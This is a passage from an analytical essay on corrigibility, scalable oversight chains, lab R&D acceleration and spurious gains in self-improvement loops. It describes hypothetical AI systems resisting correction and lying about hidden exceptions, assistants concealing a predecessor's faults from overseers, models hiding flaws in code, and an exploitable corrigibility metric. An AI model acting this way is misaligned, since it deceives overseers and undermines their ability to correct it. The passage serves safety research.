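Byrnes suspects that errors will affect an agent's wish to be corrected. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, so it can drift in many directions. In a true basin, something has to pull it back from all of them. Suppose there are a million directions, and the agent has a 99.999% chance of recovering from drift in each. If these chances are independent, its chance of recovering from drift in all of them is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.005%.

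Several people replied that the chances are not independent. The same reasoning would imply that valleys hardly exist, because the ground must rise in every direction from the lowest point. Valleys exist because the same geological processes shape all their sides, and a single reason might likewise protect an agent against every kind of drift. An agent that understood what a change would do to it could refuse the change, as most people would refuse a pill that made them slightly more willing to commit murder. Training and self-modification may also change a system in only a small fraction of the possible directions, so little follows from the number of directions alone.

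Byrnes's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an agent can't foresee what its own learning will do to its goals. He illustrates this with an AI that wants whatever its supervisor wants. As it studies her, it realises how much she loves her best friend, and it begins to care about the friend too. It decides to obey the supervisor unless she tries to harm her friend. She doesn't intend to, so its behaviour stays the same. But if she ever told it to drop the exception, it would refuse, and it might lie about having one.

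Such an agent might obey more than 99.9% of instructions and still resist the one correction that would make it fully corrigible. A system can therefore behave almost exactly like a corrigible one and still be outside the basin. Developers can't simply train this resistance away, because Byrnes knows of no formula for corrigibility that training could use, and a reward based on behaviour gives the same score to a corrigible agent and to one that only acts corrigible.

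One commenter answered that drift threatens every goal, not just corrigibility, and that agents should get better at keeping their goals stable as they become more intelligent. Byrnes agrees that the problem is general, but he thinks what matters is whether an agent learns to do this before it becomes dangerous enough for a change in its goals to be catastrophic. He concedes that his story about the friend is invented and treats the AI too much like a person, but he thinks the same is true of the original argument for a basin.

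### Running out of visible problems

Corrections can outpace new errors only if someone notices the errors. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects developers to fix every flaw their tests reveal and then get stuck while the most serious flaws remain.

He compares them to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must build a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake can reveal leaks but not what large waves do to rusted bolts, so the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about what it wants.

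Gillen lists flaws that might appear only then. A system might behave well out of habit, then drop the habit after examining it. It might want something it has no realistic chance of getting during testing. Or it might consult an imagined overseer only when it believes she knows more than it does, and stop once it knows more than any person.

Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and tests can reveal 16 of them. If each round of testing finds and fixes half of the remaining visible flaws, one visible flaw is left after four rounds. The developers see a 94% drop in visible flaws, but the total has fallen by only 75%, from 20 to 5, and further testing can remove only one more. In practice they might achieve less, because the easiest way to fix a fault in a neural network is to train it on examples of the fault. This can leave the cause in place while removing the symptom, which was the developers'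 evidence that something was wrong.

A corrigible agent would want to help, but Gillen thinks it would be in much the same position as its developers. Before its circumstances change, it can only guess how it will react, and afterwards it may no longer want to help.

A commenter asked why there couldn't be a stage in between, when the agent notices the first signs of trouble and reports them. Gillen accepted that this could happen with gradual changes, such as an agent slowly coming to know more than its overseer. But he expected many changes to be sudden, because an agent that examines a habit will usually decide at once whether to keep it. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to break habits they have already rejected, and many lose their religious faith in stages. Gillen agreed that loss of faith is a decent analogy and that catching such a process partway can sometimes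 work. It is therefore unclear how much warning developers would get.

Gillen considers this path to powerful AI almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on searching hypothetical designs for flaws that tests would miss. He acknowledges that someone looking for such flaws may come up with many that are very unlikely. His argument is a good reason not to treat a run of clean tests as proof, but it isn't a basis for estimating how many hidden flaws a real system would have.

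### Corrigibility as the only goal

Gillen helped change the mind of Max Harms, one of the main defenders of the basin idea. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *0. CAST* (2024), he had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) made the same proposal for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems.

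An AI with a goal such as curing cancer has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to resist being switched off. Harms argued that an AI whose only goal was corrigibility would have no such reason, and that an almost corrigible one would help its developers to fix the rest. But he also saw an opposing effect that might make an almost corrigible AI less corrigible as it learned, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. He disagreed with Christiano's view that corrigibility would emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences.

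Harms debated Gillen on the podcast Doom Debates in November 2025, and days later Harms published a list of serious flaws in his own proposal. One is that a system can be close to full corrigibility in its behaviour but far from it in its design, so the small steps suggested by the image of a basin may not get it there. If no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, for example, removing the last fault would require a completely different kind of system, and such a large change could easily take the system out of the basin. When a commenter suggested that developers might not need large changes, or could take care to land in the basin again, Gillen asked how they would know whether they were in it.

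Harms also found a disastrous error in his mathematical measure of corrigibility. The measure was supposed to reward an AI for giving people power, in the sense that what they ask for makes a difference to what they get. It draws two sets of wishes, A and B, at random, and compares two imaginary cases:

score = (value by A's standard if a person who wants B asks for A) − (value by A's standard if a person who wants B asks for B)

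Suppose A and B can each be tea or coffee, and by A's standard the drink A names is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. An obedient AI serves whatever people ask for, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0 if A and B are the same drink and 1 − 0 = 1 if they differ. Its average score is 0.5.

Another hypothetical AI serves people who ask for something they don't want, but causes a disaster worth −10 whenever someone asks for what they do want. If A and B are the same, both cases end in disaster and the score is 0. If they differ, the score is 1 − (−10) = 11. The average is 5.5, far above the obedient AI's. Real people usually ask for what they want, so this AI would nearly always cause a disaster.

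This is an exploitable gap in an evaluator that was designed to measure corrigibility. Harms reports that no reader had pointed out the gap, although few had checked the mathematics closely. He now doubts that testing can produce a corrigible AI without a much better theory of how AI systems work. But he still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, because developers who narrowly miss it have a better chance of recovering.

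### Whether a capable agent would correct itself

Roger Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* that sufficiently capable agents might enter the basin on their own. An agent that cared enough about what people want would realise that it did not fully understand this and would try to learn more, either because it worked out the need for itself or because it found the idea in the research literature.

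Dearnaley requires that the agent be willing to change its goals, that it care about what people want, and that its changes on balance bring it closer to what they want. An agent that consulted only its present goals would refuse to change them, so it needs another standard, which he finds in the idea of purpose. In his view, living things get their purpose from evolution, and things that people build get theirs from their makers. An AI that accepted this would see its goals as an imperfect attempt to carry out its makers' intentions and would want to improve those goals.

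The weak point is the step from understanding to wanting, because an agent may fully understand what its makers intended and still not want to do it. Dearnaley accepts that an AI that doesn't care about people's wishes is outside the basin. His argument could widen the basin for agents that already care, but they could still develop an exception like the one in Byrnes's story.

An agent learning what its overseer wants may also stop listening once it is sure, a problem researchers call *fully updated deference*. In the earlier choice between two successors, asking carried a penalty of 0.05, so an agent more than 95% sure of its reading would copy that reading into its successor without asking. If the reading is wrong, the error becomes permanent.

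In the discussion of Gillen's post, Dearnaley replies that no amount of confidence makes a rational learner impossible to correct. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure of its reading of what the overseer wants, and each correction from the overseer is 20 times as likely if that reading is wrong as if it is right. Three independent corrections would lower its confidence to about 11%. But the number needed depends on how much the agent trusts the corrections. If it thinks the overseer is often confused, so that each correction is only 1.1 times as likely when the reading is wrong, it would take 73 corrections to bring its confidence below 50%.

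Gillen objects that such an agent isn't corrigible in the intended sense, since corrigibility is supposed to survive mistakes in the agent's design, such as a false belief that the overseer is usually confused. Christiano's act-based agent avoids this problem in principle. It accepts correction because its overseer wants it to, however sure it is of its own view. This doesn't settle whether training can produce an agent like that.

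There is very little experimental evidence on this. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Harms, essentially nobody has followed up the proposal to make corrigibility the only goal with benchmarks, training runs or papers. Researchers could start by deliberately making a model misread an instruction, letting each generation help prepare the next one's training data, and measuring whether the misreading fades. They could make the misreading separate from the model's wish to be corrected in some runs and part of that wish in others, as in the office example, and estimate h for each. Such an experiment could reveal a basin under test conditions, but Gillen's objection concerns flaws that appear only outside those conditions.

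## Human judges assisted by earlier systems

An overseer can correct only the mistakes she recognises. Recognising them gets harder as systems improve, because she may have to judge a proof she can't follow or a program too long for her to read. Research on *scalable oversight* seeks ways for a weaker judge to reliably supervise a stronger system. The main proposals all give the judge some help from AI, and *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) groups them by method: splitting a task into simpler parts, having a model write critiques, and having AI systems debate each other.

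In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The researchers also found signs that a model could distinguish a bad answer from a good one without stating what was wrong with it. An overseer who relies on the model's critiques won't learn about the flaws it leaves out. If her verdicts are then used to train the next assistant, the flaws she missed can persist in it.

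### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described iterated amplification in 2018. A person splits a question that is too hard for her into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer without splitting the question. The new assistant replaces the old one, and the person uses copies of it to work on harder questions.

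Suppose an overseer has to find out whether the records of a drug trial mention a serious side effect, and her assistant can read 30 pages at a time. She gives ten copies 30 pages each and so covers 300. The next assistant, trained on many such cases, can handle 300 pages by itself. Ten copies of it cover 3,000 pages, and ten copies of its successor cover 30,000, but she still reads at most ten reports per question.

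Suppose the first assistant doesn't recognise the side effect when a doctor has abbreviated its name. The copy with the relevant pages reports nothing, and the overseer concludes from ten clean reports that the records are clean. Her reasoning is sound, but one of the reports is wrong. Her conclusion becomes training data, so the next assistant learns to overlook the abbreviation too. The mistake is now harder to find, because the new assistant gives her a single verdict on 300 pages, whereas in the first round she could have opened the 30 pages behind any report.

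Splitting also gives errors more chances to occur. If each of ten reports is right 95% of the time and one wrong report spoils the answer, the overseer is right 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. An assistant that learned to match her would be right on 60% of the 300-page questions, and ten such answers would all be right only 0.6% of the time. She could give every batch of pages to three copies and take the majority verdict, which would raise the 60% to 93% and the 0.6% to 87%. But these figures hold only if errors are independent. Three copies of one model would probably all miss the same abbreviation, and voting doesn't improve accuracy if they share every mistake.

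Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a short program in place of the person. The model learned to solve them about as well as one trained on the correct answers, though it learned more slowly. The researchers already knew an exact way to split each problem into simpler ones, but nobody knows an exact way to do this for deciding whether a research plan is wise.

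### Recursive reward modelling

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a related method in the same year. It uses earlier systems to help people compare the outputs of later ones. Writing a novel was one of their examples, because a person who had to read every draft could give very little feedback. The training could go as follows:

1. People compare summaries of single chapters, which they can check against the text, and developers train a reward model on their choices.
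2. Reinforcement learning against this reward model produces an assistant that summarises chapters.
3. The overseer uses the assistant's summaries to compare whole novels.
4. Her comparisons train a second reward model, which supplies the reward for a system that writes novels.
5. The new system helps her to judge a harder task.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the result as a recursive structure in which increasingly capable reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems. The proposal relies on work being easier to check than to do. For example, most educated people could summarise a chapter even if they couldn't write a good novel.

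An assistant's error enters at step 3. For example, a character might die in chapter 4 of one novel and reappear in chapter 9, while the summaries leave out such contradictions. The overseer then can't tell this novel from a consistent one with the same plot, so she chooses by the quality of the prose. The second reward model learns not to reward consistency. If contradictions make it easier to write exciting scenes, reinforcement learning will produce more contradictions.

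In iterated amplification, an assistant trained to imitate the overseer's combined answers copies a gap in her judgement, whereas a system trained to earn a high reward from her judgement can also learn to exploit the gap. The fault is easiest to catch at step 1, where people can still compare a summary with the chapter. By step 4 they would have to read the novels, which the method was meant to avoid.

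### How reliability changes along a chain

Suppose each new assistant has a 10% chance of acquiring a serious fault that the overseer misses, such as no longer reporting one kind of security hole. The long-run damage depends on whether later checks can find inherited faults. If they remove an inherited fault with probability r per round, the chance that the current assistant is faulty settles at 0.1/(0.1 + r).

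| Chance of removing an inherited fault, per round | Faulty after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, if old and new errors are unrelated | 10% | 17% | 17% |
| 5%, if they mostly coincide | 10% | 54% | 67% |
| 0, if each assistant conceals its predecessor's fault | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |

All three chains look equally safe after one round. The first behaves like the simple model of inherited error with h below 1, because each check gives the overseer another chance to recover. In the third, the overseer depends on an assistant that doesn't report the fault she is looking for.

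A second assistant helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the 10% arises because one new assistant in five has a fault and the overseer misses half of these faults. If the second assistant would also miss half, but independently of the overseer, a new fault gets through in only 5% of rounds. If no faults are later removed, the chance of a fault after ten rounds then falls from 65% to 40%. It stays at 65% if both miss the same faults, as model judges often do.

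The 10% would probably also rise as the systems become harder to judge, unless the assistants improve at least as fast as the systems they help to check.

### Two tests of chained supervision

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested one step of such a chain, using a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4. They also tried a longer chain on chess puzzles, in which a model had to find the best first move. A small model trained on correct solutions labelled puzzles for a larger model. That model labelled puzzles for a still larger one, which then labelled them for the largest.

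They measured how much of the possible gain each student achieved:

share recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 40%, the student scores 55% and the ceiling is 70%, the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. When a small model supervised a much larger student directly, the student's accuracy levelled off as its size grew, but with two models in between, accuracy kept rising with size.

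This result did not carry over well to language tasks. In early tests, the chain brought only small improvements, and it brought none when the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to what a reward model does. The weak supervisors in the experiment also made only honest mistakes and hid nothing. A student model with enough prior knowledge can often avoid learning such mistakes.

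In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) used four games to study systems that try to beat their overseer. In Debate, the two sides argue for different answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and the other tries to find it. The other two games were Mafia, a party game about exposing a secret enemy, and Wargames. From many matches between models of different strength, Engels estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the general ability of each side. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step.

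Engels measured ability in Elo points. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. A simplified version of the calculation shows when intermediate steps help. Let g be the gap at each step, and let a be any advantage that the rules give the overseer. Her chance of success at that step is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((g − a)/400))

and every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in equal steps, the chances are:

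| Steps | Overseer has no advantage | Overseer has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% |

Extra steps only add chances to fail unless there is an advantage. If there is one, a second step helps because it makes each gap much easier to handle, but further steps do more harm than good. Engels likewise derived an optimal number of levels from the relationships measured in the games.

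At a total gap of 400 points, nested oversight succeeded in an estimated 51.7% of cases in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were lower for stronger systems. These are low success rates for a method in which each success leads to trusting the next system. Real overseers can do things the games don't allow, such as running a program many times or rejecting a system just because it looks suspicious, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The difference between Debate and Backdoor Code may be more informative, because it suggests that a chain could work for one kind of judgement and fail for another, even with the same models.

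### Who evaluates at the laboratories

No laboratory is known to run either method in its full form, but AI already does much of the work that people then have to judge. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of typing it. Each engineer contributed about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

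The figure also matters for code review. An engineer who spends an hour a day reviewing code has 18 seconds per line if there are 200 lines, but just over two seconds if there are 1,600. She can review for longer, check only a sample, or become an assisted judge by letting another model read the code first.

Anthropic also uses its models to measure how much they contribute to its research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as rated by its own models. That figure was for August, up from less than 1% in February. A model that sees every step of Claude's recorded work but none of the conversations in which people settled on the plan could easily give Claude too much credit. The increase would be more reliable than the 26% figure if the same rater applied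 the same standard in both months. An error in this rating would mislead readers but wouldn't directly affect the next model, because the rating isn't used to select training data or candidates.

Tests with fixed answers are becoming less useful for this purpose. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lowered its confidence in its assessment because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). Staff opinion is a weak substitute. In May, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms of the staff survey behind that conclusion included the small sample and the framing of the questions.

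Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a later claim that Mythos had quadrupled Anthropic employees' productivity. Taken literally, the claim means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as making every technical employee work four times as fast, even in meetings and when thinking. This is very unlikely, according to the post.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

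From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff got a much closer look at how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI. They interviewed about 15 key employees and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and records of AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team's members did not all agree.

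The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or those models are less tuned to benchmarks than their competitors.

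The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in the trend. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October. METR saw their scores, but Brinsa notes that it neither asked for nor received access to the models. When models finish training at that pace, a new generation can appear while an outside review of the last one is still under way.

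#### How much of the speed comes from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people now run experiments they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement.

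In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, but they could be consistent with projects going about twice as fast. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI speeds up twelvefold and the other half to waiting for training runs, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of its original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

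People still seem to direct most of the work. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR's analysts, who were judging Anthropic from outside, also used AI. Anthropic gave them free access to its models, and Bot Mutiny reports that they used the models mostly for data analysis.

METR's main caveat is that the acceleration might hold only for work that software or a language model can grade, and not for "messy" tasks that are harder to define, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. When a language model does the grading, preferences it shares with the model being graded could also inflate the score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions that the estimate could instead be too low if automating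 more research tasks speeds up progress further.

#### What the public could check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

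Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for accelerating, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He promised that the company's own analysis would follow within weeks. Mowshowitz accepts that redactions were necessary to get the report at all, but he thinks Congress should subpoena the evidence. Both concerns could be met if a legislature or a second evaluator examined the material without publishing it.

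The company's August report shows why this access matters. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was not false, but it sounded more certain than the company was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

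METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, went further and wrote that the company seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

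*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was an outside evaluation that relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. An evaluator in that position can't find a fault that the report leaves out, and a manager who reads only an AI-written summary has the same problem.

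### Handing alignment research to AI

If AI doubles the pace of development, people who study its safety may need AI's help to keep up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and wants it to advance deep learning and alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Such a system would help design the tests and training methods that developers use to judge its successors.

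The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that developers should begin with work that experiments or formal methods can check. An AI system might look for a way to stop a coding agent from inventing tool results, and people could count how often the agent still invents them. The system might also propose an explanation of how traits pass through unrelated training data. That would take longer to check, but people could test whether the explanation predicts the results of new experiments.

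Developers can also test such AI researchers directly by training a hidden fault into a model, asking the researchers to find it, and comparing their reports with the known answer. The judge then doesn't have to rely on how convincing a report sounds. The test works less well if faults that arise by accident are unlike the ones people think to plant.

The usual objection is that the work that is hardest to check matters most. For example, even if an agent passes every test today, no experiment on it settles whether it will still accept correction after redesigning parts of itself, so people would have to judge an argument. A model trained on their approval might learn to write arguments that they find persuasive, as Zhou's model learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted.

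Evaluators have begun to measure this kind of reasoning. METR (2026) included a set of rated conceptual arguments in its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Because a good score measures agreement with the raters, it can't show that a model has found a flaw they all missed. Finding such a flaw may be the most valuable thing an AI researcher could do.

Experiments also protect developers better against false results than against missing ones. If an AI system doing research reports that a method halves a model's error rate, people can measure the rate themselves. They have no comparable way to discover that the system left out a better method it had thought of, or investigated only the safer half of a problem. A system with goals of its own could do harm through such omissions without making a false claim.

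Carlsmith argues that progress on checkable work can make the rest easier to judge. Better assistants might help people find the weak step in a long argument, and better tools for examining a model's internal activity might let researchers test its motives by experiment. The size of this effect matters more than the speed of the checkable work, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a dangerous system is eight years away, and the safety research needed before it arrives would take ten years at the old pace, with half of that research checkable. AI then doubles the pace of development, so the system arrives after four years, and makes the checkable safety research ten times as fast. The safety research now takes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 years, which is still too long. Even if the checkable half took no time, the other half would take five years. But if the results of the checkable half also made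 the other half twice as fast, the total would be 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 years, and the research would be finished one year before the system arrives.

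## Telling real improvement from apparent improvement

Scores can rise round after round even when a loop improves nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyse a loop in which no proposal is better than the first system, to see how much apparent progress chance alone can produce.

### A loop with nothing to find

The loop scores the first system and then N proposals, accepting a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. All of these systems are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance error. The analysis assumes each error is an independent draw from the same distribution.

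The current version always has the highest score so far. The loop accepts the first proposal if it has the higher of two scores, which happens half the time. It accepts the second if its score is the highest of three, which happens a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(N + 1)

For 99 proposals this comes to about 4.2, and for 1,000 to about 6.5. About half of the 4.2 changes come in the first ten proposals. The record shows quick early progress and then diminishing returns, much like the record of a successful search.

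If 100 versions of an agent are equally able and the one with the highest test score is kept, its score will probably be too high. When the errors follow a bell curve, the excess averages about 2.5 standard deviations. On a 50-task test, where one standard deviation is about seven points, the agent's score would rise from about 50% to about 68% while its ability stayed the same.

The false gain is smaller when every candidate attempts the same tasks, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the scores together. If all candidates share three quarters of the variance in the errors, the false gain halves to about nine points, and if the errors are identical, the loop accepts no candidates.

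Testing the final version on new tasks gives a score without the false gain. Developers can also estimate the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled scores or with proposed changes that cannot help.

Selection also inflates the results of real loops. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a system called Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of their best candidates. In 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) finds that loops overstate their progress. Scaling down each accepted gain by an amount estimated from the loop's own records removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs. In particular settings the corrected figures were still off by between −8.5 and +5.8 points, because the records only compare candidates with one another. An error common to all the candidates doesn't show up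 in those comparisons, but a small audit set could reveal it.

### How a hidden test leaks its answers

The calculation above treats the proposals as blind guesses. A real improver learns from earlier results, so it can adapt to the particular tasks in the test, even if its only feedback is whether the loop accepted each change.

Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions, and a system that knows nothing about the subject gets about 50 right by guessing. The improver never sees the score or the answer key. It proposes changing each answer in turn, and the loop keeps a change only if the score rises, so the system ends up with the right answer to every question. After 100 proposals it scores 100%, but it would still get only about half of new questions right.

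No sensible developer would build this improver, but an improver that studies which kinds of change survived can gradually come to behave like it by accident. The damage is often smaller than the worst case. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies of ImageNet, a much-reused image benchmark, and of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, which found less overfitting than the theory allows.

Statistical corrections for repeated testing require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, but they usually assume that whoever chose the candidates had no information from the test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a promotion rule, REUSE, that drops this assumption. The improver can use separate development data without limit, but the only information it gets from the test is which candidate, if any, the loop promoted in each round.

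The test can then influence the improver's next proposals only through the sequence of past decisions. The number of possible sequences is finite, so REUSE sets its standard of evidence as if the loop had tested every candidate that any of them would have led to.

Let K be the number of candidates per round, and suppose the loop has made p promotions before round t. Those promotions could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, where C counts the ways to choose p rounds from the earlier t − 1, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. If α is the acceptable risk of any false promotion in the whole run, each comparison may use up only

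δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

The first two products divide the risk among rounds and numbers of promotions so that the total never exceeds α. With K = 8, two earlier promotions and t = 10, there are 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories and 18,432 possible comparisons. If α = 5%, the risk allowed for each comparison is only about two in a billion.

When tasks are scored pass or fail, REUSE uses only those on which the candidate and the current version get different results. It calculates the probability that the candidate would win at least as many of these as it did if each were decided by a coin toss. Suppose the two versions differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks. An ordinary test at the 5% level would require the candidate to win 113 of the 200, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points. At REUSE's threshold of two in a billion, the candidate would need about 142 wins, a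 net gain of 4.2 points, so REUSE would reject many small but real improvements. With 10,000 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, the required gain falls to about 1.9 points.

#### What the rule achieved

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a conventional machine-learning task, classifying types of forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to the classifier's design, for 200 rounds. The researchers then measured every promoted change on 50,000 examples that no method had used, and called a promotion false if it brought no gain there. These are the results of 30 runs per rule with a 2,000-example test:

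| Promotion rule | Final gain in accuracy, in points | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it scores any gain | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| A separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| A 5% risk divided equally among all possible tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE did much better than dividing the risk equally, although it allows for far more comparisons. This is likely because it uses more of the risk early, when large improvements are still available. In the first round it allows each comparison a risk of 0.16%, compared with 0.003% under equal division.

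The simplest rule made 75 false promotions but reached the same final accuracy as REUSE. In this experiment, false promotions did little lasting harm, and the main benefit of REUSE was knowing that the promoted changes were real improvements. False promotions could do more harm in a loop where a useless change adds code or weakens something that the test doesn't measure.

Labelled examples were also plentiful here. If a candidate and the current version of a coding agent differed on ten tasks in a 50-task test, REUSE would reject the candidate unless it won all ten, even in the first round. A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only the expected score on tasks of the same kind. If the score rests on wrong labels or a biased judge, a promotion can be statistically sound and still make the system worse.

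### Fresh tasks for each generation

Where new tasks are easy to produce, developers can avoid reusing old ones. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, did this with groups of four copies of a 9-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, the copies wrote plans for rearranging stacks of blocks, reviewed each other's plans and submitted one. A simulator checked which plans worked, and the researchers trained candidates for the next generation mainly on those.

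The candidate that did best on a fixed set of 300 problems was then tested against the current generation on 800 problems that no earlier round had used. It became the next generation only if it led by at least 1.645 standard errors, which a candidate of equal quality would do about 5% of the time.

All four rounds produced a new generation, with leads of 29.5, 8.0, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The last two leads were about twice their standard errors, which is fairly convincing but leaves some doubt. The 5% risk also applies to each round separately, so over four rounds with no real improvement, at least one candidate would pass about 19% of the time. REUSE instead limits the risk for the whole run.

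A statistically clear gain may not be the one developers intended. At the start, 60% of the model's calls hit a length limit, and by the fourth generation only 27% did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from finishing within the limit rather than from planning better.

He, Cai and colleagues used a looser rule for Hanabi, a cooperative card game: a candidate needed a lead of just over one standard error. A candidate of equal quality would pass that test about 16% of the time. The loop released six generations. The fourth scored 4.42 out of 25 and the sixth 4.48, on different deals, which is little evidence that the last two generations were both improvements.

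The researchers also warn that reusing tasks can block real improvements. The current version was selected partly because of lucky results on those tasks, and it keeps that advantage whenever a new version is compared with it on them. Comparing both versions on new tasks removes the advantage.

### Passing every test and failing the task

Testing on new tasks guards against lucky results, but not against a check that measures the wrong thing. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop meant to improve a robot's skills over 123 rounds. In each round, the robot attempted its tasks and an evaluator judged every step. A coding agent then used camera images of the failures to propose a fix.

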